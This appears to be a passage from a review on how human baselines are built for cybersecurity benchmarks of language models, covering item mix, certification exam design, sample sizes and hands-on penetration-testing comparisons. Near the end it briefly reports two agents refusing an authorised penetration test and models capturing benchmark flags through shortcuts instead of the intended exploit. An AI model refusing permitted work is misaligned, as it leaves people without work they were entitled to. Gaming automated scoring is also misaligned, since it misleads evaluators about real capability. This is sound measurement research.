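When Keppler and colleagues tested models on CyberMetric, even the small ones got nearly all of the easy and medium items right. Items that every model gets right can't be ranked by difficulty from the models' answers, although people may find some of them much harder than others.

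On the hardest items about the industrial standard ISA/IEC 62443, larger models did hardly better than small ones. Keppler and colleagues conclude that making a model larger doesn't by itself add this specialized knowledge, but faulty items would produce the same result.

Test designers check for differential item functioning, where people in one group do much worse on an item than people of the same overall ability in another group. With 28 people and 45 models, the margin of error for the difference in difficulty would be about one logit at best, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one for the malware items. The check would require the full answer sheets of both groups and a test that most of the models had not nearly mastered.

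### How the mix of items decides who leads

Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark score as an average over items of varying difficulty. If two test-takers have different strengths, the mix of easy and hard items can determine which one scores higher.

Suppose that people get 95% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right, and a model gets 90% and 60%.

| Share of easy items | People | Model | Leader |
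|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 87% | People, by 2.5 points |
| 80% | 84% | 84% | Tie |
| 50% | 67.5% | 75% | Model, by 7.5 points |

The people and the model are the same in every row. The model's lead in points is 20 − 25e, where e is the share of easy items, so people lead on any test with more than 80% easy items. A test designer who adds hard questions could unintentionally turn a human lead into a model lead.

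Sun and colleagues prove that changing the difficulty mix can change the gap between two test-takers by at most L × W. L is the steepest rate at which their gap changes with difficulty, and W is the average distance the items of one mix would have to move along the difficulty scale to produce the other. In the example, the gap changes by 25 points from easy to hard, so L is 25. Turning the 90% mix into the 50% mix moves 40% of the items across the whole scale, so W is 0.4. The product is 10 points, which equals the change from −2.5 to +7.5. If a model's lead on the intended mix is larger than L × W, the test will rank the two test-takers correctly.

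They also measured how far 25 popular benchmarks are from an even spread of difficulty, and found that 10 of them differ by at least a tenth of the scale. None is a cyber test. The most similar is probably MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, which differs by 0.157. They use an even spread as the default when nobody knows which difficulties matter. For a claim about security experts, the right mix would be the one experts meet at work, and no one has measured that for any of the cyber tests with a human score.

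The mix of items matters most when the model and the people have close scores or different strengths. In CyberMetric, changing the mix can no longer plausibly reverse the ranking of the best models and the average experienced volunteer. GPT-5 missed two of the 80 items, so people could outscore it on those two at most. Even if every volunteer had answered both correctly, the two items would need about a fifth of the total weight, instead of a fortieth, for the experienced volunteers to catch up. The mix still affects the size of GPT-5's lead, because adding more items like the five hardest would lower the human average much more than the model's.

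A claim that a model beats experts on a knowledge test therefore applies only to that test's mix of items, unless the model leads at every level of difficulty. Without collecting more answers, researchers could group the items by the share of people who got them right and report the human and model scores for each group. They should use half of the volunteers to group the items and compare the model with the other half, so that luck in the first half's answers does not bias the comparison. In the example, readers would then see that people lead by 5 points on easy items and the model leads by 20 on hard ones, and could weight the groups to suit their own purpose.

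## How exam boards and other sciences set a human reference point

Exam boards come closest to knowing which questions security experts face at work, because a certificate has little value if the exam is unrelated to the job. The association ISC2 awards CISSP, a widely held certificate for security professionals. According to ISC2 (2024), volunteers who hold the certificate update the list of tasks in the job about every three years. Other holders rate the importance and frequency of each task in a survey, and a second group of volunteers uses the ratings to decide how many questions each subject gets. The cycle from this analysis to a published exam takes at least 15 months, including four to six months to write the questions (ISC2, 2021).

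### Trying out new items on real candidates

A CISSP candidate answers between 100 and 150 items in at most three hours, and 25 of them are unscored. According to ISC2's *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, these are new items under evaluation for future exams, and candidates can't distinguish them from the scored ones. This practice, called pretesting, therefore yields answers from people who are trying hard. At 25 each, 1,400 candidates could supply 350 answers to each of 100 new items, whereas AI Showdown collected about four answers per item.

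Candidates also have more at stake than volunteers. ISC2's *Certification Candidate Bulletin* requires a 30-day wait after a first failure and allows at most four attempts in 12 months. Staff supervise the exam at a test center, and ISC2 can cancel a result if it suspects fraud, including after a statistical check of the answers.

EC-Council, another certification body, tries out a complete exam instead of mixing in new items. According to its *Exam Development Procedure & Item Challenge*, candidates sit a beta version under the same conditions as the real exam, and EC-Council uses the spread of their scores to calibrate the final version. In both cases, the candidates chose to sit the exam and most have presumably studied for it, so an item may not be as difficult for them as for an experienced professional who hasn't studied in years.

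Once ISC2 knows how hard each item is, it can match items to the candidate. The exam opens with an item well below the passing standard. After each answer, a program re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks the next item so that the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting it right. From the 100th item on, the exam ends as soon as there is 95% confidence that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. If that hasn't happened after 150 items, the result depends only on whether the final estimate meets the standard.

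### How a panel sets the pass mark

Pretesting shows how hard the items are, but people have to judge how much a candidate must know to pass. ISC2 does this with a version of the Angoff method, which many certification exams use. A panel of certificate holders makes the judgment, and a psychometrician (a specialist in test measurement) trains and guides them.

1. The panel discusses what a minimally competent candidate knows and can do, meaning someone who only just deserves the certificate.
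2. Each expert reads every item and estimates what share of such candidates would answer it correctly.
3. Each expert's estimates, added up over all items, give that expert's pass mark.
4. The average of the experts' pass marks is the panel's recommendation.

A committee of ISC2 board members then makes the final decision, according to ISC2's *Examination Scoring FAQs*. The following invented example has three experts and five items.

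| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 3.35 | 3.15 | 3.55 |

The average of the three sums is 3.35 out of 5, or 67%, so an exam with 100 items like these would have a pass mark of 67. If the board replaced item 1, which nearly everyone gets right, with one that half the borderline candidates would miss, the average would fall to 2.95, or 59%. The standard is the same in both cases, but the harder set needs a lower pass mark.

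The estimates in step 2 are predictions of difficulty, like the labels that question writers assign, and experts may have forgotten what beginners find hard. EC-Council has its panel answer the items as well as rate them, and excludes item writers from the panel. A board can also compare the estimates with pretest results, but researchers with an untested set of questions can't.

### Why 70% of a practice bank is not a pass

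ISC2 reports results on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and sets the pass mark at 700, which does not necessarily mean 70% correct. On an exam where everyone answers a fixed set of items, ISC2 converts the number of correct answers to this scale so that the pass mark is always 700. In the invented example, 700 would correspond to 67 correct answers out of 100 on one set of items and 59 on the harder set.

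The CISSP exam program keeps choosing questions that the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly, so strong and weak candidates alike get about half of them right. Strong candidates pass because the questions they answer correctly are harder, not because they answer a larger share correctly.

To interpret a score on a practice bank, we therefore need a measure of how hard the bank is. Suppose the practice items are 1.5 logits easier than items at the CISSP passing standard, and ignore guessing. A borderline candidate, whose ability is exactly at the standard, would get 82% of the practice items right. A model that got 70% would be about 0.65 logits below the standard, and would get only 34% of items at the standard right, compared with 50% for the borderline candidate. If the practice items were instead half a logit harder than items at the standard, the borderline candidate would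 get 38% of them right, and a model that got 70% would pass comfortably.

A hundred items can also be too few to show that a model passes. A model that gets 70 of 100 items right has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%, so it would not meet ISC2's 95% rule even on a bank with a known pass mark of 65%. Practice banks also rarely follow the subject weights from the job survey, and a model may have seen their questions in training.

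Researchers could still set a meaningful pass mark for an existing test by having a panel rate its questions. Ten certified practitioners who spent a minute on each of CyberMetric's 80 questions would need about 13 hours in total. The resulting pass mark would be better than the 80% that Keppler and colleagues assumed for CyberCertBench, because it would be based on the test's actual questions.

### Panels of specialists in biology and other sciences

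Researchers outside security have built human reference points by having specialists answer questions in their own field. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) compares the scores of experts in the question's field with those of skilled people from other fields who may search the web. A large gap between the two groups is evidence that the questions need specialist knowledge, not just general reasoning and search skills.

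A cyber security test could use the same comparison, with software engineers who have never worked in security as the second group. The comparison would also reveal questions whose wording gives away the answer, and CyberMetric may contain some of these.

Models have since come close to perfect scores. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a subset of GPQA, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on September 1, 2026, with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Scores have saturated despite GPQA's careful human comparison, so Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

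The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) goes further in matching questions to people, since virologists answered only questions in their own sub-specialty. The questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), which counts 322 questions in the test, the experts scored 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

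The scoring may explain much of why experts scored only 22.1% on VCT. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question in VCT and similar tests has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. With six statements, someone who judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 0.78⁶ ≈ 22.5% of the time. Matching o3's 43.8% would take about 87% accuracy per statement, so a gap of nine points per statement becomes a gap of more than 20 points per question.

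Guessing rarely works in this format. Someone marking statements at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Single-choice cyber tests lose much more information to guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the expert virologists 15 to 30 minutes for each question and let them use any resource except language models and help from colleagues. The CyberMetric volunteers took 30 to 45 seconds per question and answered from memory. The virologists lost to a model despite the time and resources they had, which is stronger evidence of what the model adds than a win over people on a quick recall test. But an expert given that much time answers only two to four questions an hour.

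*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on two open models, gives a human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, the biosecurity organization whose researchers worked on VCT. That is almost twice the 22.1% for VCT, and the difference may come from the selection of questions, the scoring rules, or both. A report that quotes a human score for such a test should therefore include the scoring rule and the set of questions.

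The question sets also differ between people and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, covers the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which also tests laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio says a score of 31% exceeds the median of expert biologists, who answered subsets of questions tailored to their expertise. All 13 models in the report scored higher, from 48.3% to 61%, but on the complete set. SECURE has the same mismatch, but on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the models lead by at least 17 points, so they would probably still rank above the median expert if both had answered the same questions.

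OpenAI also collected its own baseline. Its staff turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into open-ended ones and had 19 scientists, all with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory work, answer them. The median scientist scored 42%, and the consensus of the experts scored 54%. In August 2025, all the models in the card scored below both figures. A cyber study could report a consensus score too, because security teams discuss difficult cases and a group may be the right comparison for a model at work. A consensus score is also less sensitive to gaps in one person's knowledge.

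Matching people to topics is spreading beyond virology. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the results of experiments, the human participants answered tasks in their own domains and subdomains. In contrast, many respondents in the car security study came from outside the car field.

### Paying for effort without rewarding cheating

Paying participants for high scores gives them a reason to work hard, but also a reason to consult a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without access to language models. Most of the participants who did the written tasks were on-site staff who earned an hourly wage with no performance bonus. Zhang and colleagues argue that these participants had little to gain from cheating.

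Novices without model access also had to switch Google to its "Web" tab, which hides AI-written answers. The platform logged every call to a model. Each test had a code name so that participants couldn't easily look it up, and the supervising researchers didn't have the answer keys, except for two tests whose answers were already public. Some participants still found questions from those two tests online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers for one of them early. They could not rule out that someone used a model outside the platform.

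Novices with model access were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Even a few participants who secretly use a model can therefore distort a human baseline, which is why the precautions are worthwhile. If one person in ten copied from a model that scores 97%, and everyone else averaged 75%, the human average would rise by about two points.

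Paying people per question creates a different problem, because they earn more by answering faster. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test with several correct options per question, hired non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. It paid them $0.84 per question, citing GPQA's recommendations on fair wages. A worker who spent the required minimum of two minutes on each question would earn about $25 an hour, and one who took five minutes would earn about $10. It also added meaningless answer options to identify workers who clicked at random.

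Workers on SATA-BENCH could look up terms on Google or Wikipedia but could not ask a language model. They got 17.9% of the questions exactly right. SATA-BENCH collected nine answers to each of 1,604 questions, then drew one at random from those that passed the checks and counted it as the human answer. Using all nine would have shown more accurately how hard each question was, without collecting more data.

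### What the reporting rules require

A human baseline is useful only if readers can find out how researchers produced it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They note that much of it would also suit cybersecurity. Three of its criteria concern human baselines. On each criterion in the standard, a report can earn either credit for meeting a minimum or full credit.

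- **People:** The minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, the report must also describe recruitment and disclose likely sources of bias.
- **Scores:** The minimum is a summary statistic, such as the average. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty, a reason for the choice of statistic, and any differences between the tests that people and models took.
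- **Conditions:** The minimum is the time allowed and the resources people could use. Full credit also requires the incentives and the time people actually spent on a typical question.

Applied to four of the cyber studies, the criteria give the following picture.

| Study | People | Scores | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | Full: number, experience, degrees and recruitment channels | Minimum: averages and individual scores | Minimum: time taken and the closed-book rule |
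| SECURE | Minimum: number and experience, not recruitment | Minimum: averages per subset | Below minimum: no time limit or rule on aids |
| Car security test | Minimum: number and self-rated expertise | Minimum: average and standard deviation | Below minimum: no time limit or rule on aids |
| AI Showdown | Below minimum: experience given only for the conference as a whole | Minimum: average failure rates | Below minimum: a penalty for slowness, but not the time allowed |

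The conditions column has the lowest scores, although conditions are the easiest to report. A sentence on time and permitted aids would have raised SECURE and the car security test to the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues grade the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a clearly described convenience sample scores higher than an unexplained representative one. CyberMetric's full credit for recruitment therefore doesn't mean that its sample was good.

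McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers who report no human baseline to explain why and to give another point of comparison, along with its main uncertainties. CyberCertBench's assumed pass mark could serve as one if the paper explained how well the mark fits the benchmark's mix of questions.

McCaslin and colleagues rely heavily on recommendations for human baselines that Wei and co-authors published in 2025. Wei and co-authors advise choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which works out how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They also warn that recruitment can bias the sample, that incentives can change scores considerably, and that a test shortened to save money may no longer be comparable with the one the models took. Each of these four points applies to at least one of the cyber studies.

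*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 46 criteria covering the whole life of a test. Three of the design criteria concern reference points: the lowest and highest possible scores, the human level, and the level of random guessing. Reuel and colleagues applied the checklist to 24 benchmarks and found that most don't report whether differences between scores are statistically significant. The checklist is less useful than STREAM for judging a baseline, because a test can meet the human-level criterion whether its baseline comes from three students or three hundred professionals.

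Standards have not solved the problem yet. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Each report included some of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields in the paper's scheme.

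### A design for a cyber baseline

A better baseline for security knowledge would begin by defining an expert, which could be someone with at least five years of work in a specialty and a current job in it. Researchers could recruit 15 experts in each of four specialties, such as cloud security, incident response, software vulnerabilities and industrial systems. They would also need five people per specialty with one or two years' experience. If the experts don't score higher than the juniors, the test is probably measuring something other than expertise.

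Recruitment should start from a list of people, such as certificate holders, whom ISC2 already emails for its job surveys. Researchers can invite a random sample from the list and report how many declined. Such a list misses good practitioners who never took an exam, so a second list from employers would help. Nobody who wrote or checked the items should take part.

Each specialty would have 60 items that people wrote from real work, and no model in the comparison should have written or screened them. Experts would answer only the 60 items in their specialty. Every model would answer all 240 items once, with the same permitted aids, and its score in each specialty would be compared with that of the experts who answered the same items. Researchers would keep the items unpublished until they had tested the models. In a pilot, they can remove items with wrong keys or two defensible answers,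 but they should base the decision on a review by a specialist who hasn't seen how people or models did, so that the pilot favors neither side.

At two minutes per item, with no penalty for slow answers, the session would last two hours. People would take the test closed-book, in a test center or on a locked computer under video supervision. The researchers would then compare the test takers' wrong answers with those of popular models, as Tihanyi and colleagues did. With this much supervision, a modest bonus for high scores is reasonable. In a model report that McCaslin and colleagues invented to illustrate STREAM, 15 experts get $200 an hour for up to eight hours, with bonuses of $50 to $200. At that hourly rate, 60 experts for two hours would cost $24,000, not counting bonuses, the juniors' pay, item writing and supervision.

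That is also what the 15 experts in the invented report would cost for eight hours each. The better way to spend the money depends on three sources of luck in the human average: which people take part, which items are on the test, and which answer a given person happens to give to a given item. If P is the number of people, I the number of items and N the total number of answers, then

95% margin = 1.96 × √(σ²ₚ / P + σ²ᵢ / I + σ²ᵣ / N)

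- σₚ is the spread in ability between people. The scores of CyberMetric's experienced volunteers suggest about 10 points, after subtracting luck.
- σᵢ is the spread in difficulty between items, here assumed to be 20 points.
- σᵣ is the remaining variation in single answers, about 37 points when the average is 75%.

If everyone answers every item, so that N = P × I, the margins in percentage points are as follows.

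| People | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±8.0 | ±6.7 | ±5.9 | ±5.5 |
| 30 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 | ±4.6 | ±4.1 |
| 60 | ±6.2 | ±4.8 | ±3.8 | ±3.2 |
| 120 | ±5.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.3 | ±2.7 |

Adding only people or only items soon stops narrowing the margin of error. With 50 items, the margin can't fall below ±5.5 points however many people take part, and with 15 people it can't fall below ±5.1 however long the test is. The error from the choice of items matters when researchers want to generalize to a whole field of knowledge, but some of it cancels out when they compare scores on the same items.

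People don't all have to answer the same items. If 15 people answer 240 items each, they give 3,600 answers in 120 hours of work, and the margin of error is ±5.8 points. If 60 people all answer the same 60 items, the number of answers, the hours and the margin are the same. If those 60 people instead each answer 60 of the 240 items, assigned by specialty, the margin falls to ±3.8 points for no extra pay.

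This arrangement gives less certain results for single items and single specialties. Each item gets 15 answers, so the standard error of its share correct is about 11 percentage points. The average for one specialty, with 15 people and 60 items, has a margin of ±7.6 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many experts and four times as many items in the specialty, and would cost $24,000 for each of the four specialties.

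These margins depend on guesses about how much people and questions vary, which a pilot can replace with measurements. A mixed model, which has one term for each person and one for each question, estimates both kinds of variation from the answers. Zhang and colleagues used such models to compare what their participants wrote. If experts in a specialty varied by 15 points instead of 10, the margin for that specialty would grow from ±7.6 to about ±9.5, and recruiting more people would narrow it more than writing more questions.

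## Comparisons in which professionals do hands-on security work

A baseline with this design would still compare how well experts and models answer questions. Employers hire security staff to find weaknesses in networks, investigate alarms and repair systems. A model scoring higher than experts on a test matters to employers mainly if it predicts that the model would also do this work better.

### The same models on both kinds of test

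Researchers could check this by giving many models both a knowledge test and a practical one, then reporting how closely the scores correlate. No published study seems to have done so. Ji and colleagues come closest, relating their CTFKnow results to earlier results on hacking tasks, but they had at most five models to compare. They conclude that missing tools and awkward environments limit models' performance.

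Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran four models on several knowledge tests and on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Model | SecEval | CTIBench, multiple choice | CyberMetric, first 4,500 items | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72 | 73 | 89 | 31 |
| alias0 | 78 | 75 | 88 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 73 | 87 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 67 | 88 | 10 |

Across these four models, the correlation with Cybench is 0.12 for CyberMetric, −0.40 for SecEval and 0.48 for CTIBench. With only four models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the data are consistent with almost any true relationship. The CyberMetric scores also lie within two points of each other, while the Cybench scores differ threefold, so CyberMetric can't predict which of these models will do better at something else.

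Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that security knowledge doesn't imply the ability to attack and defend, citing scores of 70–89% on knowledge tests and 20–50% on practical ones. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) makes the same argument about GPT-4o, which scored 87.83% on CTFKnow's single-choice questions but solved only 19.5% of competition tasks. Such gaps prove little by themselves, because even a strong test-taker scores lower on a harder test.

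A change in the ranking is better evidence. In the table, alias0 leads on SecEval and CTIBench but solved less than half as many Cybench tasks as alias1. Both models come from Alias Robotics, where Sanz-Gómez and most of her co-authors work.

Practical scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and divide up a task. Before switching to a newer model, Ji and colleagues raised the number of tasks solved from 39 to 73 out of 100 by adding better tools and a searchable library of hacking knowledge. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares published benchmarks and finds that adding a scaffold makes more difference than moving to the next generation of models. A quiz usually tests the model alone, so its score doesn't measure the scaffold's effect.

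### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had cybersecurity professionals and AI agents search for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in live use. The machine learning conference ICLR accepted their paper, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, for 2026.

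Lin and colleagues recruited the ten professionals through word of mouth, security communities and professional organizations. Most held a hacking certificate, and seven had found publicly cataloged software flaws. Each received a flat $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The agents included existing ones, such as OpenAI's Codex, and the researchers' own ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model directs other models working in parallel. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

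Every valid finding earned points for its severity (W, from 1 to 8), for how hard it was to detect (DC) and for how hard it was to exploit (EC):

- points = W + DC + EC, if the participant exploited the weakness
- points = W + DC − 0.2 × EC, if the participant only confirmed that it existed

For example, a critical weakness with a difficulty of 3 on both scales was worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed. Invalid reports earned no points and carried no penalty.

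| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional P1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mix of models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional P2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional P4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
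| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| – | Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 | 34.3 | 26.9 | 61.2 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, and the other version outscored five. Codex outscored two, and CyAgent outscored none. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck early.

ARTEMIS only narrowly took second place. The individual findings listed in the paper's appendix add up to 72 severity points for P4, eight more than in the ranking. That would bring P4's total to 93.8, only 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS. The ranking also depends on the scoring formula, but ARTEMIS would still come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

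Even if the ten people had been a random sample, which they were not, outscoring nine of them would be consistent with outscoring anywhere from about 60% to 98% of similar professionals. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests. They also note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and that the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

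According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of their scaffold after studying how P2 had worked. If that version is the one that placed second, its design was based partly on the methods of one of the people it was compared with.

The ten professionals together found 49 distinct weaknesses, most of which only one or two people noticed. An employer who could hire a whole team would therefore compare ARTEMIS's nine findings with a much larger number, though ten people cost more than one agent.

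GPT-5's quiz score would have been little help in predicting this ranking. GPT-5 beat every CyberMetric volunteer, but on the university network it scored below the professionals' average with all five scaffolds that used it, two of which found nothing. The evidence that some agents can match professionals at this work comes from the practical test, where a version of ARTEMIS that used other models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI came second.

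Cybench scores didn't predict the ranking on the live network either. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance, but on the live network ARTEMIS scored almost three times as many points as CyAgent. If a practical test predicts live performance this poorly, a multiple-choice test probably predicts it even less well.

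A follow-up experiment suggests one reason. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints at five levels of detail. It found each weakness at least once. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one when told only which machine to examine. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble spotting a weakness than exploiting it. Multiple-choice questions help with the spotting because the correct answer is among the options.

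### Competitions with thousands of human teams

Hacking competitions offer much larger human samples, though the entrants range from schoolchildren to professionals. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports results from seven of them. In picoCTF 2025, a contest aimed at high school students, Claude placed 297th out of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%. About 3,900 teams solved no challenges, and Claude was in the top 5% of the rest.

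A few weeks later, Claude entered PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the DEF CON competition, which attract some of the best teams in the world. It solved no challenges in either, although about 70% of the PlaidCTF teams also solved none. Anyone claiming that a model beats 97% of human teams should therefore describe those teams, just as anyone reporting a quiz baseline should describe the volunteers.

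Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared agents with people at a 24-hour campus contest, using 17 challenges that neither side could have seen before. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study. They were mostly undergraduates and could use an AI assistant. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second.

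People and agents also found different challenges hard. About 92% of the agent runs solved one logic challenge that only 44% of the human teams solved. People did better on reverse engineering, working out how a program functions without its source code. The mix of challenges can therefore determine whether people or agents score higher, as the mix of items can in a quiz.

Security contests in which people compete without AI are becoming rare. In the NeuroGrid competition, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision completed significantly more challenges than 958 human-only teams (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*). At a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, though the best human team still solved more challenges than the best AI team (Help Net Security, *The best human hacking team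 still out-solved the best AI team*). The Swiss university EPFL banned language models from its own contest (EPFL, 2026). Without such a ban, a leaderboard no longer shows what people can do without AI.

### Finding an attack in the logs

Agents have done less well at defense. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) covers a contest in which ten college teams of eight students each and a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents protected networks from live attackers. The agents finished seventh of 11.

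*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on threat hunting, the search for traces of an attack that no alarm has reported. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had to flag the exact time of every malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of malicious events on average.

To pass, a model had to reach at least 50% recall, the share of malicious activity it finds, in every category of attacker behavior. Opus 4.6 reached 50% in five of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.6's overall recall of 3.8% unless the five categories contain few events or the pass rule uses a coarser measure. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* supports the second explanation. It describes a wider run of 11 models in which Opus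 4.6 found 4.49% of the events but had a separate "coverage" score of 0.46. GPT-5 found 2.24% of the events, and no model passed.

Neither account mentions human participants. The 50% rule is the designers' own minimum for unsupervised work, much like the assumed pass mark in CyberCertBench. Models in the wider run could make at most 50 database queries per hunt, and an experienced analyst with the same limit might also miss most of the events. The results therefore show that these models did badly, but not whether people would do better. Simbian, which made the benchmark, sells AI agents for security work, so it benefits when plain models look inadequate.

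### How practical baselines differ from quiz baselines

| Baseline | People | Incentive | Time | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 28 volunteers | None reported | 40–60 minutes | None | Share of 80 items correct |
| AI Showdown | 279 conference attendees | Place on a leaderboard | Limit on each question | No rule reported | Share of answers correct |
| University network | 10 professionals | Flat $2,000 | About 10 hours within 4 days | Computer with standard hacking tools | Points for severity and difficulty |
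| picoCTF 2025 | 10,460 teams | Place on a leaderboard | About 10 days | No rule reported | Points for solved challenges |
| Campus contest | 95 players | Place on a leaderboard, $10 for joining the study | 24 hours | AI assistant for study participants | Points for solved challenges |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | None | – | – | – | Share of malicious events flagged |

The professionals on the university network had at least ten times as long as the CyberMetric volunteers and could use their usual tools, so their scores are better evidence of how they perform at work. They were paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra by cheating or working harder. The instructions that Lin and colleagues published neither allow nor forbid AI assistants.

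Few seasoned experts took part in either kind of study. CyberMetric had five people with more than ten years' experience, and the network study had ten professionals in total. All ten also worked on the same network, so its particular equipment could affect the results more than any single question could in an 80-item quiz. The ranking might have been different on a network with other equipment. For example, most participants found one serious weakness that ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with a graphical interface, while ARTEMIS exploited an old server that people gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

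Automatic scoring can also overstate skill in practical tests. Most hacking benchmarks give a model credit for submitting the hidden string, however it obtained it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines runs by six models on four such benchmarks. The typical share of strings that models recovered by exploiting the weakness ranged from 62% on Cybench to 86% on CTFTiny. The rest came from shortcuts, which raise a practical score much as lucky guesses raise a quiz score. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by having people check every reported weakness with the university's IT staff.
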